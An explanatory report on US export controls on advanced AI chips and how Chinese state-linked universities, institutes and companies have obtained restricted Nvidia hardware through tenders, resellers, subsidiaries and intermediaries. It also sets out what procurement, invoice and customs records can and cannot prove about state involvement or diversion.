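# How Chinese state-linked companies obtain restricted AI hardware, and what counts as proof of state involvement

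## What hardware is restricted, and what makes a Chinese buyer "state-linked"?

Between November 2023 and February 2024, buyers of servers containing advanced Nvidia chips included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, an AI institute in Shandong province and the earthquake bureau of Hubei province. US law barred Nvidia and its partners from selling these chips to China. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war*, citing a Reuters review of public tenders, reported that eleven little-known Chinese retailers supplied the servers. The purchases and sales were legal in mainland China.

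Restricted hardware is any AI chip, server containing such chips, or chipmaking tool that needs a US licence before it goes to China or to a buyer headquartered there. The United States began restricting these sales in October 2022, under rules written and enforced by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. Many of the Chinese buyers have a documented tie to the state and are usually called "state-linked". The term covers both a ministry's own university and a private company in which a state fund holds 1%, so it does not by itself imply that the state controls the buyer or ordered the purchase.

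### Chips, servers and the need for many of them

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that carries out many multiplications and additions in parallel, with very fast memory mounted beside it. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Server makers such as Super Micro and Dell commonly mount eight in one machine, joined by links fast enough for them to work as a single computer. A server containing a controlled chip needs a licence, just as the chip does. Some public accounts give quantities in servers and others in chips, so figures for the same hardware can differ by a factor of eight.

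The number of chips a buyer obtains matters because a few chips cannot train a large model in a practical amount of time. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the current licensing dispute, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk when its training reaches 10^25 operations. A training run of that size would take one H200 about 800 years, an eight-chip server about a century, and ten thousand H200s about a month.

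Running a trained model takes chips too. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills just over seven of these chips, not counting the memory needed to handle users' requests. A company with millions of users needs many servers to run such a model.

Chipmaking tools are the machines that print, etch and deposit the layers of a chip. The United States restricts them with the longer term in mind, because a country with enough good tools can make its own AI chips.

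### Five ways of controlling a sale

BIS can require a licence because of what the product is, where it is going, where the buyer has its headquarters, what the buyer will do with it, or who the buyer is. Several of these reasons can apply to one sale.

The product test for AI chips is based mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest category, as do some less powerful chips that have high performance relative to their area. BIS also claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology or software.

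Destination matters because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups. China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, and BIS names Macau separately but treats it the same way. Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has also required a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries with a high risk of diversion.

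Headquarters controls also apply to a company's operations abroad. An exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre in Europe if the owner's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains. The exporter therefore has to identify the local subsidiary's beneficial owner, the person or body that ultimately owns or controls it.

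End-use controls depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. They cover military uses, supercomputers and factories for advanced chips. Since November 2026, they have also covered data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies over a network.

The Entity List publicly names foreign companies, institutes and people to whom nobody may send controlled goods without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. For many entries, the licence requirement covers everything under US export jurisdiction, including ordinary office computers. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act lets BIS list foreign persons it determines to be a threat to US national security and foreign policy. The amount of evidence BIS needs for this is a separate legal question.

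A listing applies only to the legal entity it names. When BIS listed the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, it had to name dozens of affiliates individually. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would automatically extend the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027, most recently through its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). New listings have also slowed. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported in July 2026 that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had criticised the Commerce Department for adding no Chinese company to an export control list since the previous October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. Meeks accused President Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China".

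None of these tests depends on whether the Chinese state owns shares in the buyer. A state-owned company and a private one need the same licence for the same chip if both are based in Shanghai, are buying for civilian use and are not on the Entity List. State ties matter indirectly, as evidence that a buyer serves the military or belongs on the Entity List.

### From the first controls to the H200 licences

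BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools. A chip was restricted if both its processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips reached set thresholds. Nvidia responded lawfully with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought those chips under the controls, and added the headquarters rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much weaker processor with fast memory, to stay within the new limits. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the component that feeds data to an AI chip, and to more chipmaking tools.

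Since then, Washington has both tightened and loosened its controls. The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the long-term trend as progressive expansion "in fits and starts". According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials objected that Washington was now trading national security decisions for trade concessions or government revenue, after years of refusing to negotiate with Beijing on such terms.

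On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. Until the rule followed in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had reviewed applications to export such chips under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse them. It now reviews them case by case, which Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls a significant change. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

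The new policy limits chips to a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The figures below, calculated from the makers' published specifications, show which chips meet both limits.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position under the January 2026 ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | Below both; made for China and licensed separately since 2025 |
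| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Below both |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Just below both |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Above both |

In December 2026, Nvidia has some chance of getting a licence for the H200 and for weaker chips that it also sells in the United States. The B200 and related chips in the newer Blackwell generation are still subject to the presumption of denial.

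The conditions appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An applicant has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the US market;
- total exports of that chip to China and Macau will stay at or below 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States;
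- the chips are not for a military or weapons use, no party to the sale is on the Entity List, and no listed or military user will get remote access;
- the buyer screens its own customers and has described its physical security, and the applicant has given BIS a list of intended remote users based in China and seven other countries, or with parent companies there;
- a buyer that rents out computing will not pass on models trained on the chips to users whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees;
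- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from every shipment.

The January policy covers only exports from the United States. A shipment straight from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, so the chips must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff. The charge is probably an import duty because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points to a 1976 Supreme Court decision that let the president impose licence fees on imports for national security reasons. The policy also excludes Chinese companies' foreign operations. A Beijing company may get a licence to install H200s in Beijing, but BIS still presumes denial for its data centre in Malaysia.

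Much of this depends on what the buyer tells the exporter. The laboratory can confirm a chip's speed but not who will later log in to it. For that, the exporter passes on the buyer's own account of its screening, which BIS reserves the right to check by any method it considers appropriate.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed requests to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals, which date from December 2025 to May 2026, included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The committee stressed that the Pentagon designates Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies, a label both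 reject. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and does not in itself create an export licence requirement, so another part of the US government can approve sales to a company on it.

Far fewer chips seem to have reached the mainland. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing was running its own approval system and that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Hong Kong figure needs some caution, because Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. That would be $4,000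 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either the stock built up over several quarters or the estimate is too high. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these products to China, and gave no reason. The licensing policy therefore remains in force, but Nvidia is selling few or no chips to China under it.

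### Whom the law binds

US export law mainly restricts those who supply goods, whether they export them from the US, re-export them from a third country, or transfer them to a new user inside a country. It also forbids buying goods that the buyer knows were supplied in breach of the export rules. American prosecutors can charge a Chinese buyer on that ground, but they can do little to reach one who stays in China, where the purchase is legal. This is why a Chinese institute can advertise openly for a chip that no American company may sell to it. It also explains the role of the intermediary, a company that buys hardware for another party to own or use, because the legal risk falls on whoever moves the goods across the border.

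Third countries take their own positions on export controls. Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries," according to its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), although it expects companies there to take such controls into account. But it does prosecute fraud, and between February 2025 and July 2026 it charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud by false representation in the purchase of servers, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In such a case, a Singapore court has to decide whether someone deceived a supplier, but need not decide whether the chips reached China or whether the Chinese state wanted them.

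### The Chinese state as an owner

The Chinese state owns companies through many separate bodies, whose interests can differ. The top body, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), acts as shareholder for about a hundred large groups under the central government. Provinces and cities have their own asset regulators. Shanghai's, for example, controls the carmaker SAIC. A company is a state-owned enterprise if any of these bodies, central or local, holds a controlling stake in it.

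The three main telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are central state-owned enterprises. They also run some of the country's largest data centres and cloud services, so they buy AI servers both to use themselves and to rent out.

Mixed-ownership companies have both state and private shareholders. Some are state companies that have sold shares to private investors. In 2017, for example, China Unicom sold shares in its listed arm to investors including Alibaba and Tencent, and the state kept control. Others are private companies in which a state body has bought a stake too small to control the company by votes. These are called state-invested companies.

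Many of those small stakes belong to government guidance funds, in which ministries, local governments or state banks put up much of the capital and professional managers choose companies in favoured industries. The best known in chipmaking is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which the central government set up in 2014. A share register doesn't show whether such a fund is seeking influence over a company's strategy or only a return on its money.

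A small stake can also carry more power than its size suggests. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance has said the arrangement concerns licensing for its services inside China.

Universities and research institutes are public institutions without shareholders, so the state has no percentage stake in them. The Ministry of Education runs several dozen leading universities directly, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs seven with roots in the defence industry, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. These institutions often own companies, however, and the size of the state's stake is a relevant question for those.

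Ownership percentages are harder to interpret when a state body owns a company through other companies. Suppose a city owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of a data-centre operator. The city's economic share of the operator is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%, but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. If both stakes were 30%, the city's economic share would be 9%, and whether it controlled either company would depend on who held the other shares and what they had agreed among themselves.

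### Four separate claims

Press reports and official statements about state-linked buyers often run four claims together. Each needs its own evidence:

1. *The company has a state shareholder.* A government body or state fund owns part of it, directly or through other companies. A complete and current share register can settle this.
2. *The state controls the company.* A government body can decide what the company does. Chinese company law treats a holder of more than half the shares as controlling, and also a smaller holder whose votes are enough to sway shareholder decisions significantly. Control can rest on contracts or board rights too, which registers often omit.
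3. *The state directed the purchase.* A government body instructed the company to buy this hardware, or commissioned it to do so. Proof would be an order, a contract, a budget or testimony from someone involved.
4. *Someone diverted the hardware.* It went to a user, place or purpose other than the one declared or licensed. Proof has to follow the goods themselves, through serial numbers, shipping papers or an inspection that finds the racks empty.

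No claim on this list proves the next one. A Big Fund investment shows that a company has a state shareholder, but the state may not control the company. A state telecom operator may buy servers for ordinary commercial reasons, without instruction from SASAC. The state can also direct companies it does not own, as when Beijing used its power over the border to hold back H200 imports by privately controlled internet companies. A private smuggler can divert chips to a private customer without any official knowing.

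The tenders from 2023 and 2024 can be stronger evidence of state involvement than of illegal export. Hubei's earthquake bureau is part of the state, so its tender is good evidence that a government body commissioned the purchase, at least for its own use. The tender does not establish that anyone broke US export law to fill the order. Reuters could not determine whether the eleven retailers were selling stock acquired before the restrictions tightened in November 2023, and Nvidia replied that the tenders specified products that were exported and widely available before then.

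## What do purchase records show about state bodies buying restricted chips inside China?

Hubei's earthquake bureau followed the ordinary procedure for public purchases in China. A university, bureau or research institute publishes a tender with a specification, a price ceiling and a deadline. Companies bid, a committee scores the bids, and the buyer announces the winner. The winner signs a contract and delivers the equipment. Once the buyer has accepted the goods, the winner submits a tax invoice and collects the balance. Public bodies post tenders and award notices online, and most of what outsiders know about state purchases of restricted chips inside China comes from searching them.

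The winning bidder is often a small local company with no public profile. That is weak evidence of evasion, because Chinese universities buy ordinary goods from such companies too. Northwestern Polytechnical University's *Announcement of Bidding Results for the Experimental Computer Procurement Project* (2025) lists a firm whose address is a single room in Xi'an as the supplier of some HP desktop computers. Universities also appoint import agents in advance. Beihang University in Beijing appointed several for 2026 to 2029, at commissions of 0.55% to 0.8% on most purchases, according to its *北京航空航天大学资产与实验室管理处2026-2029年度外贸代理服务采购项目成交结果公告* (2026). An unknown reseller needs explaining only when it offers goods that no exporter could lawfully have sent to that buyer.

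### What each document proves

| Document | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | A public body wants goods of this specification and has a budget for them | Whether anyone won, and what the winner supplied |
| Award notice | The body chose a named supplier at a stated price, often for a stated model | Delivery, date of import and origin |
| Tax invoice | One company billed another for these goods on this date | The original seller, the date of import and the chips actually inside a server |
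| Customs record | A named company declared goods of this description at a border on this date | The true contents and the final user |

In an award notice from October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University's School of Management named Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology as its supplier for two Nvidia H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $123,000 for the pair. The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. The notice contains nothing about delivery or where the cards came from, as EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) points out. Chinese law requires procurement agencies to check that a supplier can fill an order before naming it the winner, according to Baptista's *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*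 (2026). An award is therefore better evidence than a tender that the chips exist, although a supplier can pass the check and still fail to deliver.

Investigators can use customs records to trace goods across borders. In *Covert Compute* (2026), C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade using public data, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and the mainland between 2023 and 2025. It put their total value at about $13.4 million, an average of about $268,000 per shipment, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

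C4ADS calls these shipments diverted. A record of a server leaving Vietnam for Hong Kong is good evidence of a re-export that needed a US licence. To show diversion in the strict sense, an investigator would also need to know what the buyer told the original exporter about the server's destination.

Linking one shipment to the next also takes interpretation. C4ADS (2024) identified a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers containing restricted chips from Taiwan and had also sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. This is a strong lead, but only matching serial numbers would show that a server from Taiwan went on to Beijing. C4ADS also does not trace any of its 50 shipments to a particular university. It presents the shipments and the university purchases as separate routes into China.

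### Who has bought, and how much

In its early 2024 review, Reuters examined hundreds of tender documents and found ten buyers, according to investingLive. They had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Taiwan's Gigabyte. One buyer was an investment firm owned by a provincial government. The three manufacturers said they had complied with the law and would investigate further, the South China Morning Post reported. Later that year, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for a New York Times investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. Some were on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation, and others were large universities or research laboratories.

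Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in March that four universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips over the previous year. Two of them, Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", the industry ministry's seven universities with defence roots. Harbin bought a system with eight of Nvidia's 2020 A100 chips, and Beihang bought a workstation with four. Two more universities had issued tenders for similar machines, but Baptista could not tell whether they had bought anything. Super Micro declined to comment on the documents, and Nvidia said it works closely with customers and the US government on compliance.

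C4ADS examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, bought by universities and research institutes. Several were single lines in large mixed orders, which makes them harder to spot. The examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) vary in strength. The clearest is a contract to supply four A100s to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute under the industry ministry. The supplier was a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology group, and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Another is a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards, which the university had not yet awarded. A third is a facial recognition server for Minzu University, for which C4ADS does not name a chip.

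The largest set of recent purchases comes from Baptista's November review of 26 procurement and corporate records. Besides buying two H200s, Northwestern Polytechnical signed five contracts in 2026 to rent computing from Chinese companies. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, each for a server with eight H200s, to adapt and train AI models. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly what the management school paid for one card. Another institute at the university rented at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. The university, Nvidia and BIS did not respond to Reuters, which could not find contact details for Shaanxi Bosuan.

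A week later CNN reported that at least six blacklisted universities had disclosed purchases of restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. Two of them, both known for military ties, had done so within the past few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Adding these totals together would count some universities more than once, because the same ones appear in several reviews.

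Military units also appear in the records. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government records for WireScreen, which compiles data on Chinese businesses. He described a network of 374 companies around the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, including universities, state-owned enterprises and shell companies. Tom's Hardware, summarising the New York Times's account of the same records, reported about 500 cases in which military units tried to obtain Nvidia hardware. Each attempt may have ended in a purchase, a substitute or nothing. Bloomberg found seven military-linked universities seeking access to H200s, but they too may not have obtained them.

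The known purchases and rentals are small. The 56 chips that C4ADS identified would fill seven servers, and the sixteen H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical rented in January would need about 50 years to train a model that reaches the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. But a few dozen chips are enough to adapt an existing model or simulate the airflow around an aircraft.

C4ADS believes its figures almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention and covered little more than six months. Some buyers also omit the chip's name or conceal their identity. But a search that treats every tender as a purchase will count chips that were never delivered.

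### When the supplier is an Nvidia partner

In July 2026 The Wire China, a news magazine, compared Nvidia's public directory of more than 120 Chinese partner companies with WireScreen's procurement database. At least 23 partners had won bids since 2022 from buyers on the Entity List, subsidiaries of sanctioned defence contractors, or bodies whose names were concealed in the official data. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan, or $250,000.

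This overlap shows that companies with access to Nvidia's sales network also serve military-linked customers, but not that they sold those customers restricted chips. The awards contain no proof of delivery, and many do not mention Nvidia products. Some contracts were probably harmless. Shanghai Pusai Electronics, a partner with 13 employees, won a 90,000-yuan contract to supply a workstation to a unit of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. At the prices other Chinese buyers paid in 2026, that would just about buy one A100, leaving almost nothing for the rest of the workstation. Another partner, Shandong Yiran, told the magazine that none of its military contracts included Nvidia products and that its agreement with Nvidia bars sales to blacklisted customers.

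Amax Information Technologies in Suzhou, a subsidiary of a Taiwan-listed group, is a more suggestive case. It won contracts worth more than 7 million yuan from four of the Seven Sons, including 3.25 million yuan for servers with chips that match Nvidia specifications. Amax's US office referred questions to its China team, which did not reply.

Nvidia would not discuss how it vets its partners. A spokesperson said that any company may join the network and that membership does "not mean they receive products from us". This is a fair objection to treating a directory listing as evidence of supply. The spokesperson added that China has millions of domestic chips, "more than enough for every military use", but that does not explain why Chinese universities continue to specify and pay for Nvidia chips.

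### Could the chips be old stock?

Nvidia says the products in the 2024 tenders were on the market before the restrictions, which is a plausible explanation. The wider ban took effect on 17 November 2023, as BTW Media notes, and suppliers filled the orders between 20 November and the end of February. A reseller could easily have had the servers in stock before the ban.

Whether a later purchase could have come from lawful early stock depends on the chip. Nvidia could sell the A100 to most Chinese customers from 2020 until autumn 2022, and could sell the A800 and H800 until autumn 2023. The H100 was just coming onto the market when the first controls arrived, so very little lawful early stock can exist in China. When the H200 came out, the controls already covered chips that powerful.

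The table applies these dates to purchases that Reuters found. An asterisk marks a buyer on the Entity List.

| Buyer | Date of notice | Chips | Yuan per chip | Could the chips have entered China before the controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbin Institute of Technology* | July 2025 | 8 A100s | Not reported | Yes |
| Beihang University* | March 2026 | 4 A100s | Not reported | Yes |
| Beihang University* | April 2026 | 4 A800s | 122,250 | Yes |
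| Wuhan University of Technology | 2026 | 4 A100s | 86,000 | Yes |
| Shenzhen University | September 2026 | 3 H100s | 256,600 | Very unlikely |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University* | October 2026 | 2 H200s | 437,350 | No |

An A100 sold in 2026 more likely came second-hand from a data centre that had moved to newer chips than from a stockpile built in 2022. Some Chinese companies stockpiled enough chips for up to 18 months, which would have lasted only until the spring of 2024. An A100 cost about a fifth as much as an H200, which is consistent with a second-hand sale, but an old chip smuggled in last year might cost the same as a second-hand one.

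Nvidia's explanation fits the H100 cases less well. In one of the earliest, a research institute in Guangdong awarded a Shenzhen supplier a contract for ten H100s on 9 April 2024, according to Exovera. By then the chip had been under US export controls for about 18 months, nearly its entire commercial life.

An H200 in China may have been imported under licence in 2026 rather than smuggled. A licensed import is an unlikely source for the two servers that Northwestern Polytechnical rented in January, because Reuters knew of no confirmed H200 sales to China as late as the end of March. Unless the rental companies started the service months late, their H200s either entered China without a licence or were in a data centre abroad. The records give little information about where the servers were. By October some licensed H200s had reached the mainland, and the management school's two cards could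 have been among them, but the sale would still have breached the licence conditions, which exclude anyone on the Entity List.

The date of import also matters less when the buyer is blacklisted. Beihang joined the Entity List in 2001, nineteen years before Nvidia launched the A100. A reseller inside China needs a US licence to supply it with any item under US jurisdiction, however long ago that item arrived. The Wire China notes that some Nvidia products fall outside this rule if they are made outside the United States, fall below certain performance thresholds and contain few controlled parts. A reseller selling old stock of A100s may therefore be innocent of smuggling but still have needed a licence to sell them to Beihang.

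### Sharetronic's tax invoices

Tenders mostly show purchases of a few chips at a time, but tax invoices from Sharetronic Data Technology, a listed company that sells and rents out AI servers, show a much larger quantity. Sharetronic gave banks redacted invoices when it applied for loans with servers as collateral. Bloomberg saw two invoices that named the models. They were dated May and June 2025 and covered 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers worth $92 million in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. If each server held eight chips, the 308 servers would hold 2,464, 44 times as many as C4ADS counted in the university contracts it examined.

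An invoice is stronger evidence than a tender that somebody had the goods, because it records a sale. But these two invoices record sales from Sharetronic to its own subsidiary in Shenzhen. Particle News' *Shenzhen AI Firm Discloses $92 Million in Servers With Banned Nvidia Chips* reports that they do not identify the original seller. They also name the server models but not the processors inside. Super Micro's product page lists its model with H100s or H200s. Dell's model can take those chips, but it can also take Nvidia's weaker H20 or chips from AMD and Intel.

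Tom's Hardware considers old stock unlikely because the United States had restricted such powerful chips before Super Micro and Dell first shipped these servers. That reasoning is sound for the Super Micro servers if they held H100s or H200s. It is weaker for the 32 Dell servers because the United States did not halt H20 exports until April 2025, so a Dell server with H20s could have entered China legally a few weeks before the invoice date.

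Sharetronic said all its servers came through "legal and compliant channels" and that it had no business relationship with Super Micro. It cited client confidentiality when Bloomberg asked about its sources. Dell and Super Micro said they had no record of sales to the company. All three statements can be true if Sharetronic bought from an intermediary. Nvidia lists a Sharetronic joint venture as a cloud partner, and a spokesperson said the venture would need licences from both governments before acquiring any H200 servers.

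The invoices are better evidence of restricted hardware in Chinese hands than most of the university tenders are. But they are not evidence of state involvement, because nothing in them connects the servers to a public body as owner or customer.

### One tender from notice to conclusion

In May 2026 the government procurement centre of Guangxi, a region in southern China, published a draft tender, *G1-000578公开招标文件预公示内容*, on behalf of Guangxi University of Chinese Medicine. The university wanted a computing server for its AI research centre, along with software, three smaller servers and a network switch, for no more than 3.705 million yuan.

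The draft requires at least eight processors but doesn't name a chip. Each processor must have at least 141 gigabytes of memory and perform at least 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's specifications for the H200 list exactly these figures, though the speed assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese chip of 2025, is well below that speed and has only 128 gigabytes of memory. The requirement is mandatory, so a bid with weaker processors would be invalid. The draft therefore strongly suggests that the university wanted H200s or something more powerful. It is also evidence of state involvement, because a public university was asking for the server and the government was paying.

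The price ceiling is just high enough to be realistic. Eight H200 cards at the price Northwestern Polytechnical paid would cost about 3.5 million yuan, leaving about 200,000 for everything else. At the average price on Sharetronic's invoices, a complete eight-chip server would cost about 2.05 million yuan, well below the ceiling. A supplier that can get servers at wholesale prices could therefore bid, but one buying individual cards at retail probably could not.

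The draft bars imported products and its scoring rules favour domestic ones, which seems to contradict the specification. But it defines an imported product as one made outside China's customs territory and brought in through customs, so a server assembled in China around American chips may count as domestic. Costello found that military procurement records often concealed American processors in the same way, inside nominally Chinese servers. The draft also requires new equipment made after 1 May 2025, which nearly rules out old stock, unless a manufacturer built a new server around older chips.

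No award notice for the project has been found. One would show that the university had chosen a supplier, and would probably give the model and price. It would be evidence that the university had agreed to buy a particular server. An investigator could then look up the supplier's owners and its other contracts.

Proof of delivery would come later. The university would pay 30% of the price in advance. It would pay the remaining 70% only after it had installed, tested and accepted the equipment and received an invoice for the full amount. *The acceptance record and evidence of the final payment would together suggest that the server had arrived.* An inspection or a photograph of the processor labels would show whether it contained H200s.

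Even if the university received an H200, that would not prove a breach of US law. The university does not appear to be on the Entity List, and since January 2026 BIS has been willing to license H200s for civilian customers in China. To prove an illegal export, an investigator would have to trace the serial numbers to the company that shipped the chips and show that it had no licence or that its licence did not cover the university.

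## How can companies tied to blacklisted Chinese firms still buy restricted chips?

An exporter checks a new customer by searching for its name on the Entity List. Since a listing covers only the legal entity it names, the exporter can still be free to sell to a separately incorporated subsidiary of a listed company. BIS has long advised exporters to treat such a tie as a warning sign and make sure the goods will not go on to the parent, but it has not told them to refuse the sale.

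IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026) notes that US law bars any company in the world from buying restricted American technology on behalf of a company on the Entity List, so a subsidiary cannot simply act as a front for its listed parent. The subsidiary also needs a licence to send its parent controlled goods or technical data. It can still send money, because the Entity List restricts goods, software and technology, unlike the US Treasury's main sanctions list, which freezes property and forbids almost all dealings. A listed parent can therefore collect the profits when its subsidiary sells restricted chips to someone else.

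A blacklisted company with an unlisted subsidiary abroad may be able to trade in new Nvidia chips without anyone breaking US law, while a blacklisted university in China can rarely get one unless a supplier breaks the law.

### Inspur and its American subsidiary

Inspur, based in Jinan in the eastern province of Shandong, is one of the world's largest server makers. An investment company owned by the province is the largest shareholder in the parent, Inspur Group, with about 39%. The group's main server business, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. Its annual reports have named Shandong's state asset regulator as its "actual controller", the term in Chinese securities rules for whoever can ultimately decide what a company does. This is unusually good evidence of state control because it comes from the company itself. However, the controller is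 a provincial body, and the filings do not show that it gives instructions about individual sales.

BIS put Inspur Group on the Entity List in March 2023, alleging that the group had acquired American goods to support China's military modernisation, but did not list its subsidiaries. Two years later BIS added six of them, five in China and one in Taiwan, for helping to develop supercomputers for the Chinese military, according to *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity. Inspur did not immediately respond to Reuters.

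Neither round of listings named the group's business in California. Soon after the 2023 listing, a sign reading "Aivres" replaced the "Inspur" sign at its Silicon Valley site, according to a New York Times investigation cited in *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026) from Taiwan's 自由時報. The Times found that the company kept the same offices and workforce. Aivres holds the highest rank in Nvidia's partner programme, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026).

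The new name made the connection harder for customers to notice but did not change the company's legal position. The California business was already a separate company, and no listing covered it under either name. The shared offices and staff matter more because they are evidence that Aivres may still be working for Inspur's wider business, which would raise the question of whether it buys on Inspur's behalf.

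The Times found from trade records that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government does not allow anyone to sell to China. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs $3 million to $4 million, according to public estimates. If all the computers were such racks, $3 billion would have bought between 54,000 and 72,000 chips, about a thousand times as many as C4ADS counted in the university contracts it examined.

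The $3 billion figure has since appeared in several places, but it probably has a single origin. In November, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that two of Nvidia's Californian customers, including Aivres, were Chinese-owned. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) includes the $3 billion figure in its account of that investigation, for which C4ADS did the analysis. Kommersant credits the figure to the Times. It would be a mistake to count the CBS report as independent confirmation.

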